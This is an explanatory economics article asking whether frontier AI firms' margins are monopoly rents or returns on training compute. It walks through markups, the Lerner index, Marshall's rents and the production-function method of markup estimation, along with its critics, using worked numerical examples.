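# Are Frontier AI Profits Monopoly Rents or Returns on Compute? How Economists Could Tell

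## What is the difference between a markup, a rent and a return on capital?

Frontier AI firms, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train and sell models at or near the highest capability available. They sell access by subscription or by the token (a word or a piece of one), and they charge far more for a token than it costs to produce. They also spend very large sums on computing power, data and staff before they have anything to sell. Drug makers and software companies follow the same pattern, and economists have long disagreed about whether prices far above running cost are a sign of monopoly or a way to recover upfront spending.

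People use "profit" to mean a markup, a rent or a return on capital. Economists distinguish the three because a company can sell at five times its running cost and still earn its owners no more than they would have made by investing the same money elsewhere.

### Paying once and paying per request

Compute is the industry's word for computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres. Training compute goes into developing a model, research experiments included, before the firm sells it. Serving compute, or inference, goes into answering customers' requests. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, write the two costs in one formula:

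C = (6nd + 2nt) / E

Here n is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), d is the number of tokens in the training data, t is the number of tokens sold, and E is the number of arithmetic operations a dollar buys. The firm pays the training cost, represented by 6nd, once, however many tokens it sells. The serving cost, represented by 2nt, grows with every token sold. A larger n raises both, so a bigger model costs more to train and run.

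The formula leaves out staff and failed experiments, which are large costs. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5, and earned roughly $2 billion above serving costs in the four months when GPT-5 was its flagship.

### The markup

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, such as another million tokens. In Hao and Merrill's formula it is a constant 2n/E per token. In practice, the next unit can cost more than the last. Anthropic, for example, paid significantly more for compute at short notice than under its multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

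The markup is price divided by marginal cost. A firm that charges $10 for something with a marginal cost of $2 has a markup of 5. The Lerner index is the gap between price and marginal cost as a share of price, (P − MC) / P, which in this case is 0.8. Abba Lerner proposed it in 1934, and Elzinga and Mills, in *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power*, credit him with turning attention from the monopolist's profits to the harm that high prices do. In this example, a customer willing to pay $6 goes without an item that would cost only $2 to produce, and that loss occurs even if the seller makes no profit.

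When a firm sets its price to maximise profit, the Lerner index equals one divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent. An index of 0.8 therefore implies an elasticity of 1.25, which is low, so the firm would lose few customers if it raised its price slightly.

Syverson (2019), in *Macroeconomics and Market Power*, gives the textbook definition of market power as a firm's ability to influence the price at which it sells, and measures it by the size of the markup. By that standard almost every company has some market power and a frontier AI firm has a good deal. But a large markup does not necessarily mean monopoly profits. In the US Justice Department's 1995 case against Kodak, the department's expert estimated a demand elasticity of 2 for Kodak film and inferred that the film sold at twice its short-run marginal cost.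 The department argued that Kodak was earning monopoly profits, but the court disagreed, reasoning that high fixed costs can also hold price above marginal cost and that Kodak's film business had enormous expenses that short-run marginal cost left out.

### The cost of capital

Economists use economic profit to tell whether a company earns more than it needs to. Economic profit is revenue minus all costs, including the return that investors require, which company accounts omit. That return is a cost because investors in a data centre or a model could have put their money elsewhere.

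Basu (2019), in *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?*, sets out the standard way to calculate the user cost of capital, which is the yearly cost of using an asset. It equals the asset's market value multiplied by the sum of the required return and the depreciation rate. The required return includes a premium for risk, and depreciation includes any loss of market value, whatever the cause. Basu cites depreciation estimates of 2 to 3 percent a year for business buildings and 31 percent for office computers. Most of the depreciation on computers reflects the falling price of new ones, since the old machines still work. A trained model similarly loses value when a competitor releases a better one, and it can lose value faster. Basu warns that economic profit is notoriously hard to measure because a firm's owners receive the required return and any excess over it together, so the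 researcher has to impute the split.

### Three rents and a shower of stones

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall used a parable to separate the different kinds of income from capital. A meteor shower drops a few thousand stones harder than diamond in one place, and nobody can find any more. The stones transform several industries. Their owners' income depends on manufacturers' demand and the number of stones, and no cost of production holds it down. This income is a scarcity rent, which is income above cost that goes to the owner of an input whose supply cannot soon expand.

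Marshall then supposes that the stones are brittle and that an inexhaustible store yields more of them at a steady cost. Any rise in their price quickly brings out new stones, so an owner earns only normal interest on what a stone costs. In the intermediate case, the stones last for years and take time to replace. Their owner has already paid for them, and for a while the income may be well above or well below normal interest on that outlay. Marshall calls this income quasi-rent, meaning income above running costs that repays an investment already made. He writes that these categories "shade into one another gradually".

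If a single authority owns all the stones and works each one as hard as is worthwhile, its surplus is still a scarcity rent, the same as competing owners would earn. If it restricts their use to raise the price, it earns something extra. A monopoly rent here means economic profit that lasts because something keeps rivals from competing it away.

Marshall's tax examples show why the labels matter. A uniform tax on the irreplaceable stones falls wholly on their owners, and every stone stays in use. A tax on printing presses also falls on the owners at first, since the presses already exist. But as the presses wear out, printers replace fewer of them, until the price of printing rises enough to cover the tax and a normal return. If a government mistakes a quasi-rent for a monopoly rent and confiscates it, there will eventually be fewer presses.

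A frontier AI firm's income could contain any of these. Chips earn a scarcity rent for whoever holds them during a shortage, and a trained model earns a quasi-rent for as long as customers want it. Any income that remains year after year after accounting for the returns on the chips and the model, and that rivals cannot compete away, is monopoly rent.

### An identity that ties them together

The markup and economic profit are linked by simple arithmetic. Take the markup, and multiply and divide it by average cost, which is total cost (user cost of capital included) divided by output:

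markup = P / MC = (P / AC) × (AC / MC)

The ratio P / AC equals revenue divided by total cost. If economic profit is a share s of revenue, total cost is the remaining (1 − s), so P / AC = 1 / (1 − s). The ratio AC / MC is a measure of returns to scale. It is above one when average cost falls as output grows, as it does for any firm with a large bill to pay up front. Substituting and rearranging gives:

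profit share of revenue = 1 − (returns to scale / markup)

Syverson notes that the identity requires only that total cost vary smoothly with output. It holds for a monopolist, for a firm with a hundred competitors, and even for a firm that sets its prices badly. The markup alone doesn't determine profit. A firm with a markup of 5 keeps 80 percent of its revenue as economic profit if its returns to scale are 1, and none if they are 5.

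Hao and Merrill's cost formula gives a rough idea of where an AI firm might fall between those extremes. When average cost is divided by marginal cost, the model's size and the price of compute cancel, so returns to scale are 1 + 3d/t, where d is the number of tokens used in training and t is the number sold. Returns to scale are 4 when a firm has sold as many tokens as it used in training, and 1.3 when it has sold ten times as many. At a constant markup of 5, the extra sales alone would raise its profit share from 20 to 74 percent. Real returns to scale are higher because the formula omits staff, experiments and the return on the money invested.

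Edward Chamberlin explained in the 1930s how a high markup and zero profit can persist together. Each seller's product is slightly different, so each has some control over its price. New sellers enter as long as there is profit to be made, taking customers from the others until price falls to average cost. Price must still be above marginal cost at that point. Basu notes that firms with low marginal and high fixed costs must charge a markup or go out of business.

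### One firm, two cost histories

Suppose a firm sells 100 of model output in a year and spends 20 on serving it, with every token costing the same to serve. It paid for the model on the first day of the year, and the model is worthless by the last day. Investors require a 15 percent return, and there are no other costs. The two columns below differ only in what the model cost to develop.

| | Expensive model | Cheap model |
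|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Serving cost | 20 | 20 |
| Margin over serving cost | 80 | 80 |
| Markup | 5 | 5 |
| Development cost | 70 | 30 |
| User cost (development cost × 1.15) | 80.5 | 34.5 |
| Economic profit | −0.5 | 45.5 |
| Returns to scale (total cost / serving cost) | 5.025 | 2.725 |

The identity holds in both columns, since 1 − 5.025/5 = −0.005 and 1 − 2.725/5 = 0.455. With the expensive model, the firm's accounts would show a profit of 10, which is less than the 10.5 the shareholders needed, since accountants subtract the 70 but make no charge for the shareholders' money.

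An outsider who knew only these firms' prices and serving costs could not tell them apart, because both have a serving margin of 80 percent and the same Lerner index. If they were forced to price at marginal cost, neither would recover any of its development cost, and neither would build another model.

Whether the expensive model earns an economic profit depends on the return investors require and how fast the model loses value. If investors required 10 percent instead of 15, the firm would earn an economic profit of 3. At 15 percent, the profit would be 34.5 if the model kept half its value at the end of the year. The same arithmetic determines whether a firm builds the model at all. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, the model supplier trains only if the margin per unit, multiplied by expected discounted lifetime usage, at least covers the training cost.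 Discounted at 15 percent, the margin of 80 is worth 69.6 when the firm decides, so it would narrowly decline to spend 70 on training.

The 45.5 looks more like a monopoly rent, but one year's figure cannot establish that, because competitors might arrive the next year. The profit might also be the reward for a risky investment that failed for other firms. Syverson describes a class of models in which firms pay a sunk cost to enter without knowing how good their product or process will be, and only the better ones survive. In these models, survivors' profits can even rise as competition gets tougher, because fewer entrants survive. With the invented firm's numbers, if fewer than about 43 in every 100 models that cost 30 found a market and the rest earned nothing, developers as a group would lose money, even though each success would show a profit of 45.5.

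### Two readings of the same margin

On the market-power reading, frontier AI firms can charge what they do because very few companies can build a comparable model and customers who need the best have little choice. Their profits last because entry is so hard. This reading can hold even if reported profits are small. Basu regards the markup as generally a better measure of market power than the profit rate, since customers lose from prices above marginal cost even when the seller breaks even. The up-front spending may itself help keep rivals out. Elzinga and Mills defend high markups in industries with large fixed costs, but make an exception for fixed costs that merely erect barriers to entry. If some of the 70 in the example was spent on staying too far ahead for anyone to follow, a profit of −0.5 would be weak evidence against market power.

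On the other reading, the margin over serving cost is the ordinary return on a costly, short-lived asset. Smith (2025), in *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?*, argued that competition among AI companies will limit what they can earn from their creations. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, stress that a business can easily switch suppliers by changing a configuration, and they expect developers to put every dollar they earn into the next training run. Their precedent is EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent its revenue from the invention on keeping its lead, and needed rescuing by 1980.

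Both sides can accept a markup of 5. They disagree about how much of the margin is left after subtracting the return on capital, and about what stops competitors from taking the rest. The margin can include both a return on capital and rent. With the cheap model, 34.5 of the 80 margin is a return on capital, and the other 45.5 may or may not be monopoly rent.

High profits in a concentrated industry may come from efficiency rather than weak competition, an argument Harold Demsetz made famous in *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy* (1973). Where no effective barrier keeps newcomers out, he argued, an industry becomes concentrated because some firms have found a better product or a cheaper way of making it. They grow at the expense of the rest and earn more because they are better. Many economists at the time had instead concluded that concentrated industries were more profitable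 because their few large firms were not competing hard with one another. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023), Demsetz got the idea from a remark he heard at the University of Chicago, that General Motors was the only car maker earning any money. If concentration alone were raising prices, the smaller car makers should have been doing well too. In the data, large firms had lower costs than small ones in concentrated industries but not elsewhere.

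The table's two columns can illustrate the argument if we treat them as rival firms charging the same price in one market. One spends 70 to build a model and roughly breaks even. The other has learned to build an equally good model for 30 and earns 45.5. Nobody has restricted output or shut out a competitor. If a regulator cut the price to remove the 45.5, the less efficient firm would go out of business and the more efficient one would have the whole market.

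Demsetz assumes that newcomers face no effective barriers, which the market-power reading denies for frontier AI. Even an advantage won fairly can give a firm power over price. Customers are less willing to leave a firm with a better model, and they have fewer alternatives as its rivals drop out. In 1977, Sam Peltzman tested the market-power and efficiency effects of concentration against each other. He found that prices rose with concentration, but that the relationship between concentration and falling average cost was much stronger.

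## How does the production-function method infer a markup without seeing costs?

Outsiders cannot calculate a firm's markup directly because they cannot observe its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Company accounts report total spending in broad categories, but not this figure. Economists who use the production-function method instead infer the markup by comparing how much the firm spends on an input it can adjust quickly with how much that input adds to output.

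The idea comes from the economist Robert Hall, whose *The Relation between Price and Marginal Cost in U.S. Industry* (1988) compared yearly changes in output with yearly changes in labour. In booms, firms in some industries produced much more with little extra labour and sold the extra output for more than the added inputs cost. To see why that points to a markup, suppose an industry spends 60 percent of its revenue on one input. If price equals marginal cost, buying 1 percent more of the input should raise output by 0.6 percent. If output rises by 0.9 percent instead, each extra dollar spent on the input brings in $1.50 at the going price, so the markup is 1.5.

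### The formula

A flexible input is one whose quantity a firm can adjust freely within the period studied, usually a year. Let V be the quantity of a flexible input, W its price per unit, Q the firm's output and P the price of that output. If one more unit of the input adds M units of output, the marginal cost of output is

MC = W / M

A firm that minimises its costs faces the same marginal cost whichever flexible input it uses to increase output. If one input could produce extra output more cheaply, the firm would already be using more of it. Researchers can therefore measure marginal cost from a single flexible input.

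The output elasticity of the input, θ, is the percentage rise in output when the input rises by 1 percent. In symbols θ = M × V / Q, so M = θQ / V. Putting this into the first equation gives MC = WV / θQ, and dividing price by marginal cost gives

markup = P / MC = θ / (WV / PQ)

WV is the firm's spending on the input and PQ is its revenue, so the markup equals the input's output elasticity divided by its share of revenue. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, use calculus to derive the same expression. They minimize the cost of producing a given output, and the Lagrange multiplier on the output constraint is marginal cost.

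A firm with no influence over its price would buy the input until the input's share of revenue equalled its output elasticity. A firm with market power stops sooner because selling more would push its price down, so the input's share of revenue stays below the elasticity. The markup is the elasticity divided by that share. The formula itself requires only that the firm produced its output at least cost, however it chose its price.

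A firm's accounts report its revenue and usually its spending on the input. For the method to work, the firm must be able to change the quantity of the input within the year, and the price it pays must not depend on how much it buys, which rules out bulk discounts and some long-term contracts. The supplier may charge its own markup, since that becomes part of the buyer's cost. The accounts don't report the elasticity, so the researcher has to estimate it.

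### A furniture maker's markup

Suppose a furniture maker sells $100 million of furniture a year and spends $68 million on wood, parts, energy and factory wages. If the elasticity of output with respect to this bundle is 0.85, the markup is 0.85 / 0.68, or 1.25.

We can check this directly. Raising the bundle by 1 percent costs $680,000 and increases output by 0.85 percent, which is worth $850,000 at current prices. An extra dollar's worth of furniture therefore costs 80 cents to make.

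Dividing revenue by the $68 million would give a markup of 1.47, which is too high. When the factory adds wood and labor but no machines, each extra 1 percent of those inputs raises output by less than 1 percent, so the next table costs more than the average one. Multiplying by the elasticity corrects for this, and the result depends heavily on the elasticity used. With the same accounts, an elasticity of 0.75 gives a markup of 1.10 and an elasticity of 0.95 gives 1.40.

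### Estimating the elasticity

The usual starting point is a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which output is a product of inputs raised to fixed powers. In logarithms it becomes a straight line:

y = θv + βk + ω + ε

Here y, v and k are the logs of output, the flexible input and capital, and β is the elasticity of output with respect to capital. The term ω is the firm's productivity, which its managers know but the researcher does not, and ε is noise, such as errors in recording output.

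Regressing y on v and k does not recover θ, because managers choose inputs partly in response to productivity that the researcher can't observe. Suppose the furniture maker becomes 10 percent more productive and responds by buying 10 percent more wood and labour. With a true elasticity of 0.85, output rises by about 18.5 percent. A researcher who sees only the changes in inputs and output would estimate an elasticity of 1.85. In real data, some changes in inputs have nothing to do with productivity, so the error is usually smaller, but it does not disappear in a larger sample. The estimate is also distorted because unproductive firms are more likely to close and drop out of the data.

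In 1996 Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes found a way to infer a firm's productivity from its investment and capital, which researchers can observe. If two firms have the same capital and one invests more, its managers probably know that it is more productive. As long as investment always rises with productivity, researchers can write productivity as an unknown function of investment and capital. Adding a flexible function of those two variables to the regression then holds productivity constant. Economists call this the control-function approach.

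Many plants invest nothing in a given year, so economists can't use investment to tell which of those plants are more productive. In 2003 James Levinsohn and Amil Petrin proposed using purchases of materials instead, since nearly every plant buys materials every year and buys more when it is more productive.

In a 2015 paper, Daniel Ackerberg, Kevin Caves and Garth Frazer pointed out a flaw in both versions. If managers choose labour by looking at the same productivity and capital that the control function already accounts for, labour does not vary independently of them, and the regression cannot separate its effect. Their solution has two stages and relies on the timing of decisions. The researcher first uses the control function only to remove the noise ε from output, then tries out values of θ and β. Each pair of values implies a productivity level for every firm in every year. Part of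 that level is predictable from the firm's productivity the year before, and the rest is unexpected.

The correct elasticities leave the surprise unrelated to anything the firm decided before it happened. Managers chose this year's capital and last year's wood purchases before this year's surprise, so neither could have responded to it. Last year's wood purchases still help predict this year's, because input prices and market conditions change slowly, which lets the researcher use them to estimate θ.

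*Markups and Firm-Level Export Status* (De Loecker and Warzynski, 2012) combines Hall's formula with the control function. Hall had used industry-level data, but De Loecker and Warzynski had plant-level data from Slovenian manufacturing, so they could estimate an elasticity and divide it by each producer's own input share to get a separate markup for each. Exporters had higher markups than other firms. Estimated markups were also significantly higher after controlling for productivity, the opposite of what the furniture example would suggest. With several inputs and imperfect measures of output, the bias in a simple regression can go in either direction.

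### Sixty years of company accounts

De Loecker and colleagues applied the method to US listed companies from 1955 to 2016, using Compustat, a database of the financial statements that companies file with the securities regulator. These companies are few but large, and they employed 29 percent of the private workforce in 2000. For the flexible input, the study used cost of goods sold, which covers materials, factory labour, energy and other expenses directly tied to production. In its main estimates, it counted selling, general and administrative expenses as fixed overhead. These include head-office salaries, advertising and most research.

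The researchers estimated a separate elasticity for each broad sector and year, using a five-year window of data. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, describe the original code, which regresses the log of sales on the logs of cost of goods sold and capital, plus the previous year's investment and capital, which stand in for productivity. The code uses the previous year's cost of goods sold as an instrument, so the regression relies only on the part of this year's cost that last year's cost can predict.

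The sales-weighted average markup fell from a 1960s peak of 1.34 to 1.21 in 1980, then rose to 1.61 in 2016. An earlier version of the paper, *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker and Eeckhout, 2017), estimated that markups rose from 18 to 67 percent above marginal cost.

Almost all of the increase came from a higher ratio of sales to cost of goods sold, not from the elasticities. When De Loecker and colleagues fixed the elasticity at 0.85 for every firm and year, the average markup followed much the same path. For a single firm with an elasticity of 0.85, a rise in the markup from 1.21 to 1.61 would mean that cost of goods sold fell from about 70 percent of revenue to about 53 percent.

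Most firms' markups did not rise. The median stayed flat while the 90th percentile, again weighting by sales, went from 1.5 to 2.5. By 2016, firms making a tenth of all sales were charging more than two and a half times their estimated marginal cost.

The average markup can also rise without any firm changing its own. If two firms each have half of all sales, with markups of 1.2 and 2.0, the average is 1.6. If the second firm's share grows to three-quarters, the average becomes 1.8. De Loecker and colleagues separated this effect, which they call reallocation, from changes in firms' own markups and from firms entering and leaving. Reallocation accounted for about two-thirds of the rise since 1980. Most of it happened within industries, so a shift of the economy towards high-markup sectors such as technology does not explain the trend.

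This also explains why studies of whole industries find a smaller rise in markups. Hall (2018), in *Using Empirical Marginal Cost to Measure Market Power in the US Economy*, measured marginal cost in 60 industries as the change in cost divided by the change in output, after adjusting for input prices and productivity. He found a typical Lerner index of 0.15, equivalent to a markup of about 1.18, and only moderate growth between 1988 and 2015. When De Loecker and colleagues combined their firms into industry totals, the rise in the average markup was about half as large.

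Sales could be moving towards more efficient firms, as Demsetz argued, or towards firms that had bought up or shut out their rivals. De Loecker and colleagues took no position in this paper on what caused this reallocation.

The size of the rise is in dispute. Benkard and colleagues found that the code had dropped 27 percent of the observations under restrictions the article did not report. With those observations restored and financial firms excluded, the average markup rose only from a little under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 by the end of the period, although sales still shifted towards high-markup firms.

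### Separating markups from overhead and profit

A high markup may be just enough to cover overhead, so De Loecker and colleagues also estimated profits. They subtracted cost of goods sold, overhead and a user cost of capital from each firm's revenue. The user cost was the interest rate less inflation, plus 12 percentage points for depreciation and risk combined.

| Sales-weighted average or total, US listed firms | 1980 | 2016 |
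|---|---|---|
| Markup | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| Overhead as a share of total cost | 15% | 21% |
| Profit as a share of sales | about 1% | about 8% |
| Stock-market value as a share of sales | under 50% | over 150% |

Overhead grew, but markups grew by more than enough to cover it. To measure the difference firm by firm, the researchers calculated the markup at which each firm would make no economic profit:

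zero-profit markup = θ / (1 − capital share − overhead share)

Both shares are fractions of revenue. If the furniture maker's capital costs $15 million a year and its overhead is $12 million, its zero-profit markup is 0.85 / 0.73, or 1.16. Its actual markup is 1.25, and the excess of 0.09 corresponds to its economic profit of $5 million. In the US data, the firms with the highest markups also had the highest overhead, but their markups were still well above the zero-profit level. The excess grew from about 0.2 in 1980 to about 0.6 in 2016.

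Some overhead may be part of production. A better logistics manager, for example, may increase the amount a firm ships. De Loecker and colleagues therefore re-estimated the production function with overhead as an input that firms cannot adjust quickly. The estimated average markup then started at around 1 and rose by about 30 points instead of 40.

Basu had also objected that a markup of 1.61 implies an implausibly high profit rate. If average cost equalled marginal cost, profits would be 38 percent of sales. De Loecker and colleagues replied that fixed costs push average cost above marginal cost, and that accounting for them lowers the figure to 20 percent. They added that the identity linking markups and profits holds for each firm but not for an average of firms. For example, two firms with equal revenue, no fixed costs, and markups of 1.1 and 3 would have an average markup of 2.05. The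 identity applied to that average gives a profit rate of 51 percent, but the firms' actual profit rates average 38 percent. With both corrections, the implied profit rate for 2016 was 5 percent, near the 8 percent they measured directly.

The profit estimates are weakest for firms that spend heavily before they sell anything. The calculation counts research as a cost in the year a firm pays for it, so money spent years earlier on a product that sells now does not reduce current profits. De Loecker and colleagues acknowledged that this could overstate profits. They calculated that unrecorded start-up spending would have to have grown from 1 percent of sales to 8 percent to explain the whole rise. The 12 points allowed for depreciation and risk are also rough, and office computers lose value much faster than that. Stock-market values avoid some of these problems because they reflect what investors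 expect to earn, but they also rise when interest rates fall, as rates did over much of the period.

### Why economists use it

The main alternative is to estimate demand. A researcher collects prices and quantities for every competing product, estimates how readily customers switch between them, and assumes a form of competition, such as each firm setting its price while taking its rivals' prices as given. The researcher then infers the marginal costs that would make the observed prices the most profitable ones. This works well for a single industry with good data, and economists have used it for cars, breakfast cereal and beer. But nobody has product-level prices and quantities for the whole economy over sixty years, and no single model of competition would suit both steel and supermarkets.

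The production-function method uses published accounts and requires no model of demand or assumption about how firms compete. De Loecker and colleagues compared their markup estimates with demand-based ones for seven industries, including airlines, cars and department stores, and found similar patterns wherever the two overlapped.

Accounts record revenue, not the number of units sold. *The hitchhiker's guide to markup estimation* (De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti, 2026) found that financial statements can still give a good measure of how markups change over time and differ between firms. Measuring the average level of markups requires data on prices. If an estimated elasticity is 10 percent too high in every year, the estimated trend in the markup is still correct, but every markup is 10 percent too high, and a firm that only breaks even could appear to earn a monopoly rent.

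## What do critics say is wrong with the method?

The markup formula divides an output elasticity by an input's share of revenue, and critics dispute both numbers. Company accounts don't report the elasticity, and the input share depends on which expenses a researcher counts as flexible. A mistake in either can invalidate one kind of conclusion but not another, so economists distinguish between the level of markups (how far price is above marginal cost), their trend over time, and their dispersion (how much they differ between firms). For example, someone who only wants to rank firms by markup doesn't need the level to be right.

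### Revenue is not output

Company accounts record revenue, not output, so most researchers estimate the elasticity from revenue, adjusted for the average change in prices across the industry. That adjustment doesn't correct for a firm's price moving differently from the average. A firm with market power has to lower its price to sell more, so when it produces 1 percent more, its revenue rises by less than 1 percent.

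*Some unpleasant markup arithmetic* (Bond, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) showed that if a researcher puts the elasticity of revenue into the formula in place of the elasticity of output, the result is exactly 1 for every profit-maximising firm, whatever markup the firm really charges. Tor Jakob Klette and Zvi Griliches had pointed out in 1996 that elasticities estimated from revenue are too low, and economists often took this to mean only that the method understates markups.

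The proof is short. Let η be the elasticity of demand, so that a firm must cut its price by 1/η percent to sell 1 percent more. Its revenue then rises by (1 − 1/η) percent. If θ is the output elasticity of an input, the elasticity of revenue with respect to that input is

θR = θ × (1 − 1/η)

A profit-maximising firm sets its price so that the Lerner index, (P − MC) / P, equals 1/η. It follows that 1 − 1/η equals MC / P, which is one divided by the markup, so θR = θ / markup. The correct formula is markup = θ / share, where "share" is the input's share of revenue. With θR in place of θ it becomes

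θR / share = (θ / share) / markup = markup / markup = 1

The furniture maker has an elasticity of 0.85, an input share of 0.68 and a markup of 1.25, which is the most profitable markup when the elasticity of demand is 5. If it buys 1 percent more wood and labour, it makes 0.85 percent more furniture. To sell the extra furniture it cuts its price by 0.17 percent, so its revenue rises by 0.68 percent. Dividing this revenue increase by the input share of 0.68 gives 1. The result would also be 1 for a furniture maker with a markup of 3.

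This is because any firm keeps buying an input until the last dollar spent brings in one more dollar of revenue. At that point the elasticity of revenue equals the input's share of revenue, whether or not the firm has market power. Bond and colleagues show that this holds for any demand curve, and also when a few large rivals compete.

Published estimates are not all equal to 1, which Bond and colleagues attribute to further errors. If an input is costly to adjust, the formula's result includes the adjustment cost as well as the markup. Some inputs, such as salespeople and designers, also help to win customers. If the furniture maker spends $7 million on salespeople and a researcher counts that spending with the wood and factory labour, the input share rises from 0.68 to 0.75 and the estimated markup falls to 1.13, although neither the price nor the marginal cost has changed. Bond and colleagues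 doubted that revenue data could reveal anything useful about markups, including their trend over time and their spread across firms.

De Ridder and colleagues accept the algebra but not that conclusion. Researchers don't estimate a separate elasticity of revenue for each firm, they point out. They estimate one set of parameters for a whole industry, and that changes the result. Consider two furniture makers with the same technology and different markups:

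| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| True output elasticity | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Input share of revenue | 0.68 | 0.425 |
| True markup | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Estimate using each firm's own revenue elasticity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Estimate using one shared elasticity of 0.55 | 0.81 | 1.29 |

An elasticity estimated from both firms' revenue will typically fall between 0.425 and 0.68. If it is 0.55, both estimated markups are wrong, and firm A appears to sell below marginal cost. But firm B's estimated markup is still 1.6 times firm A's, which matches the true ratio. If firm B's true markup rose by 5 percent the next year, its estimated markup would also rise by 5 percent.

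De Ridder and colleagues derive the size of the error for the simplest case, in which researchers use last year's input to predict this year's:

estimated elasticity = θ + cov(price, last year's input) / cov(this year's input, last year's input)

The second term is the same for every firm in the industry, so it multiplies every markup by the same constant. It is negative when firms cut their prices to sell more, and it can be positive when a lasting boom in demand raises prices and purchases together. In a simple model of demand, the estimated markups average about 1 whatever the true average is, so Bond and colleagues are right about the level of markups. They are also right about everything else if all firms face the same elasticity of demand, but then there are no differences in markups between firms to measure.

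The error is a constant only if all firms have the same output elasticity. When the elasticity depends on each firm's mix of inputs, the error varies across firms. De Ridder and colleagues used simulations to test how much this distorts the estimates. They generated 200 artificial economies, each with 1,600 firms in 180 markets over 40 periods, and estimated markups as if they could see only revenue. The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true markups, and at least 0.88 under different assumptions about technology and demand. In the main simulation even the average estimate was correct, because swings in demand offset the effect of price cuts.

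They then used records from French manufacturers for 2009 to 2019. The French statistical office collects quantities as well as revenue, so they could estimate each firm's markup both ways. Within industries, the average correlation between the two sets of markups was 0.61, and 0.80 for year-to-year changes. The elasticities from quantities were 38 percent higher on average than those from revenue, so the markup levels were very different.

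In the simulations, the researchers know the correct form of the production function and every firm shares it. Researchers working with real data can't count on either. The French comparison is more realistic, but both of its estimates come from the same formula, with materials as the flexible input. A fault in the formula would affect both estimates, and the correlation between them would not reveal it.

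### Which costs rise with output?

In *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?*, Traina (2018) objected to De Loecker and colleagues' treatment of selling, general and administrative expenses as fixed overhead. Traina argued that these expenses belong with the variable costs because marketing and management get the product to the customer, and revenue comes from final sales. These expenses had grown from about 12 percent of US listed companies' operating expenses in 1950 to 22 percent.

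Traina's average markup depends heavily on which costs are counted. With the cost of goods sold alone, it rose from about 15 percent above marginal cost in 1980 to 40 percent. With all operating expenses, it rose from just under 10 percent to about 15 percent, its level in 1950.

To show that the extra expenses vary with output, Traina repeated the estimate with a production period of three years instead of one. Costs that are fixed over one year should vary over three, but the markups were almost the same. Traina also found that selling and administrative expenses change smoothly from year to year, without the jumps expected of fixed costs. Neither test is decisive. A company whose head office adds a few people every year has smooth costs, but it could still ship one more table without hiring anyone. Selling and administrative expenses also include most research spending, which a company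 does not need to repeat for each unit it sells.

Researchers can leave marketing out and still get the right markup from the cost of goods sold, as long as they use the right elasticity for that cost. For example, a company with revenue of 100 might see its cost of goods sold fall from 70 to 60 while its marketing and management costs rise from 10 to 20. If the elasticity stays at 0.85, the markup has risen from 1.21 to 1.42. But if the company now relies more on marketing and less on its factory, the elasticity may have fallen to 0.73, in which case the markup has not changed.

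When De Loecker and colleagues allowed for this by treating overhead as a separate input, about three-quarters of the rise in markups remained. Their measured profits also grew even after they deducted all overhead, which would need another explanation if markups had barely risen. So overhead probably explains part of the increase. How much depends on how much overhead a company could cut if it sold a little less, which isn't recorded in company accounts.

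### One firm, two markups

The formula should give the same markup whichever flexible input is used. Raval (2022), in *Testing the Production Approach to Markup Estimation*, checked this by estimating markups from labour and from materials in seven datasets: manufacturing surveys from Chile, Colombia, India and Indonesia, the accounts of manufacturers in the United States and southern Europe, and the internal records of a large American retail chain.

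The two markups differed everywhere and tended to move in opposite directions. In India, a plant whose materials markup was 1 percent higher than another's had a labour markup about 0.5 percent lower. Among listed US manufacturers, the average labour markup rose by 91 percent between 1970 and 2010, while the average materials markup fell by 46 percent. A markup calculated from labour and materials together hardly changed. A researcher's choice of input could therefore determine whether market power appeared to rise, fall or stay about the same.

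Labour may not be flexible. Hiring and firing cost money, and a large local employer can hold wages down by hiring fewer people. De Ridder and colleagues show that in such cases the formula recovers the markup multiplied by the distortion in the input market, and advise using the input whose market is least likely to be distorted. Raval tested this explanation by splitting materials into energy and raw materials, neither of which has hiring costs. The markups calculated from them still followed different trends. He also compared stores of the retail chain within the same local labour market, where wages and the chain's power over workers should be the same. The negative relationship between the labour and materials markups was almost as strong as before.

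Raval's preferred explanation is technology that makes one input more productive than the others. The standard approach assumes that a better-run firm gets more out of all its inputs in the same proportion. Suppose instead that one furniture factory has software that lets each worker process more wood. The factory needs fewer workers for the same output and spends relatively more on wood. In the example below, this automated factory and a conventional one both have a true markup of 1.25, but the researcher wrongly applies the conventional factory's elasticities to the automated one.

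| | Conventional factory | Automated factory |
|---|---|---|
| True elasticity of labour | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| True elasticity of materials | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Labour share of revenue | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Materials share of revenue | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Estimated markup from labour | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Estimated markup from materials | 1.25 | 1.04 |

The labour markup is too high and the materials markup too low, as in Raval's data. Adding the two inputs together gives a markup of 1.25 for both factories here, because the inputs' combined share is the same in each. In general the combined figure is less wrong, but Raval shows that when labour and materials are hard to substitute for one another, an improvement in labour productivity also lowers the combined elasticity somewhat. If researchers ignore this, decades of labour-saving technology will look like a gradual rise in markups.

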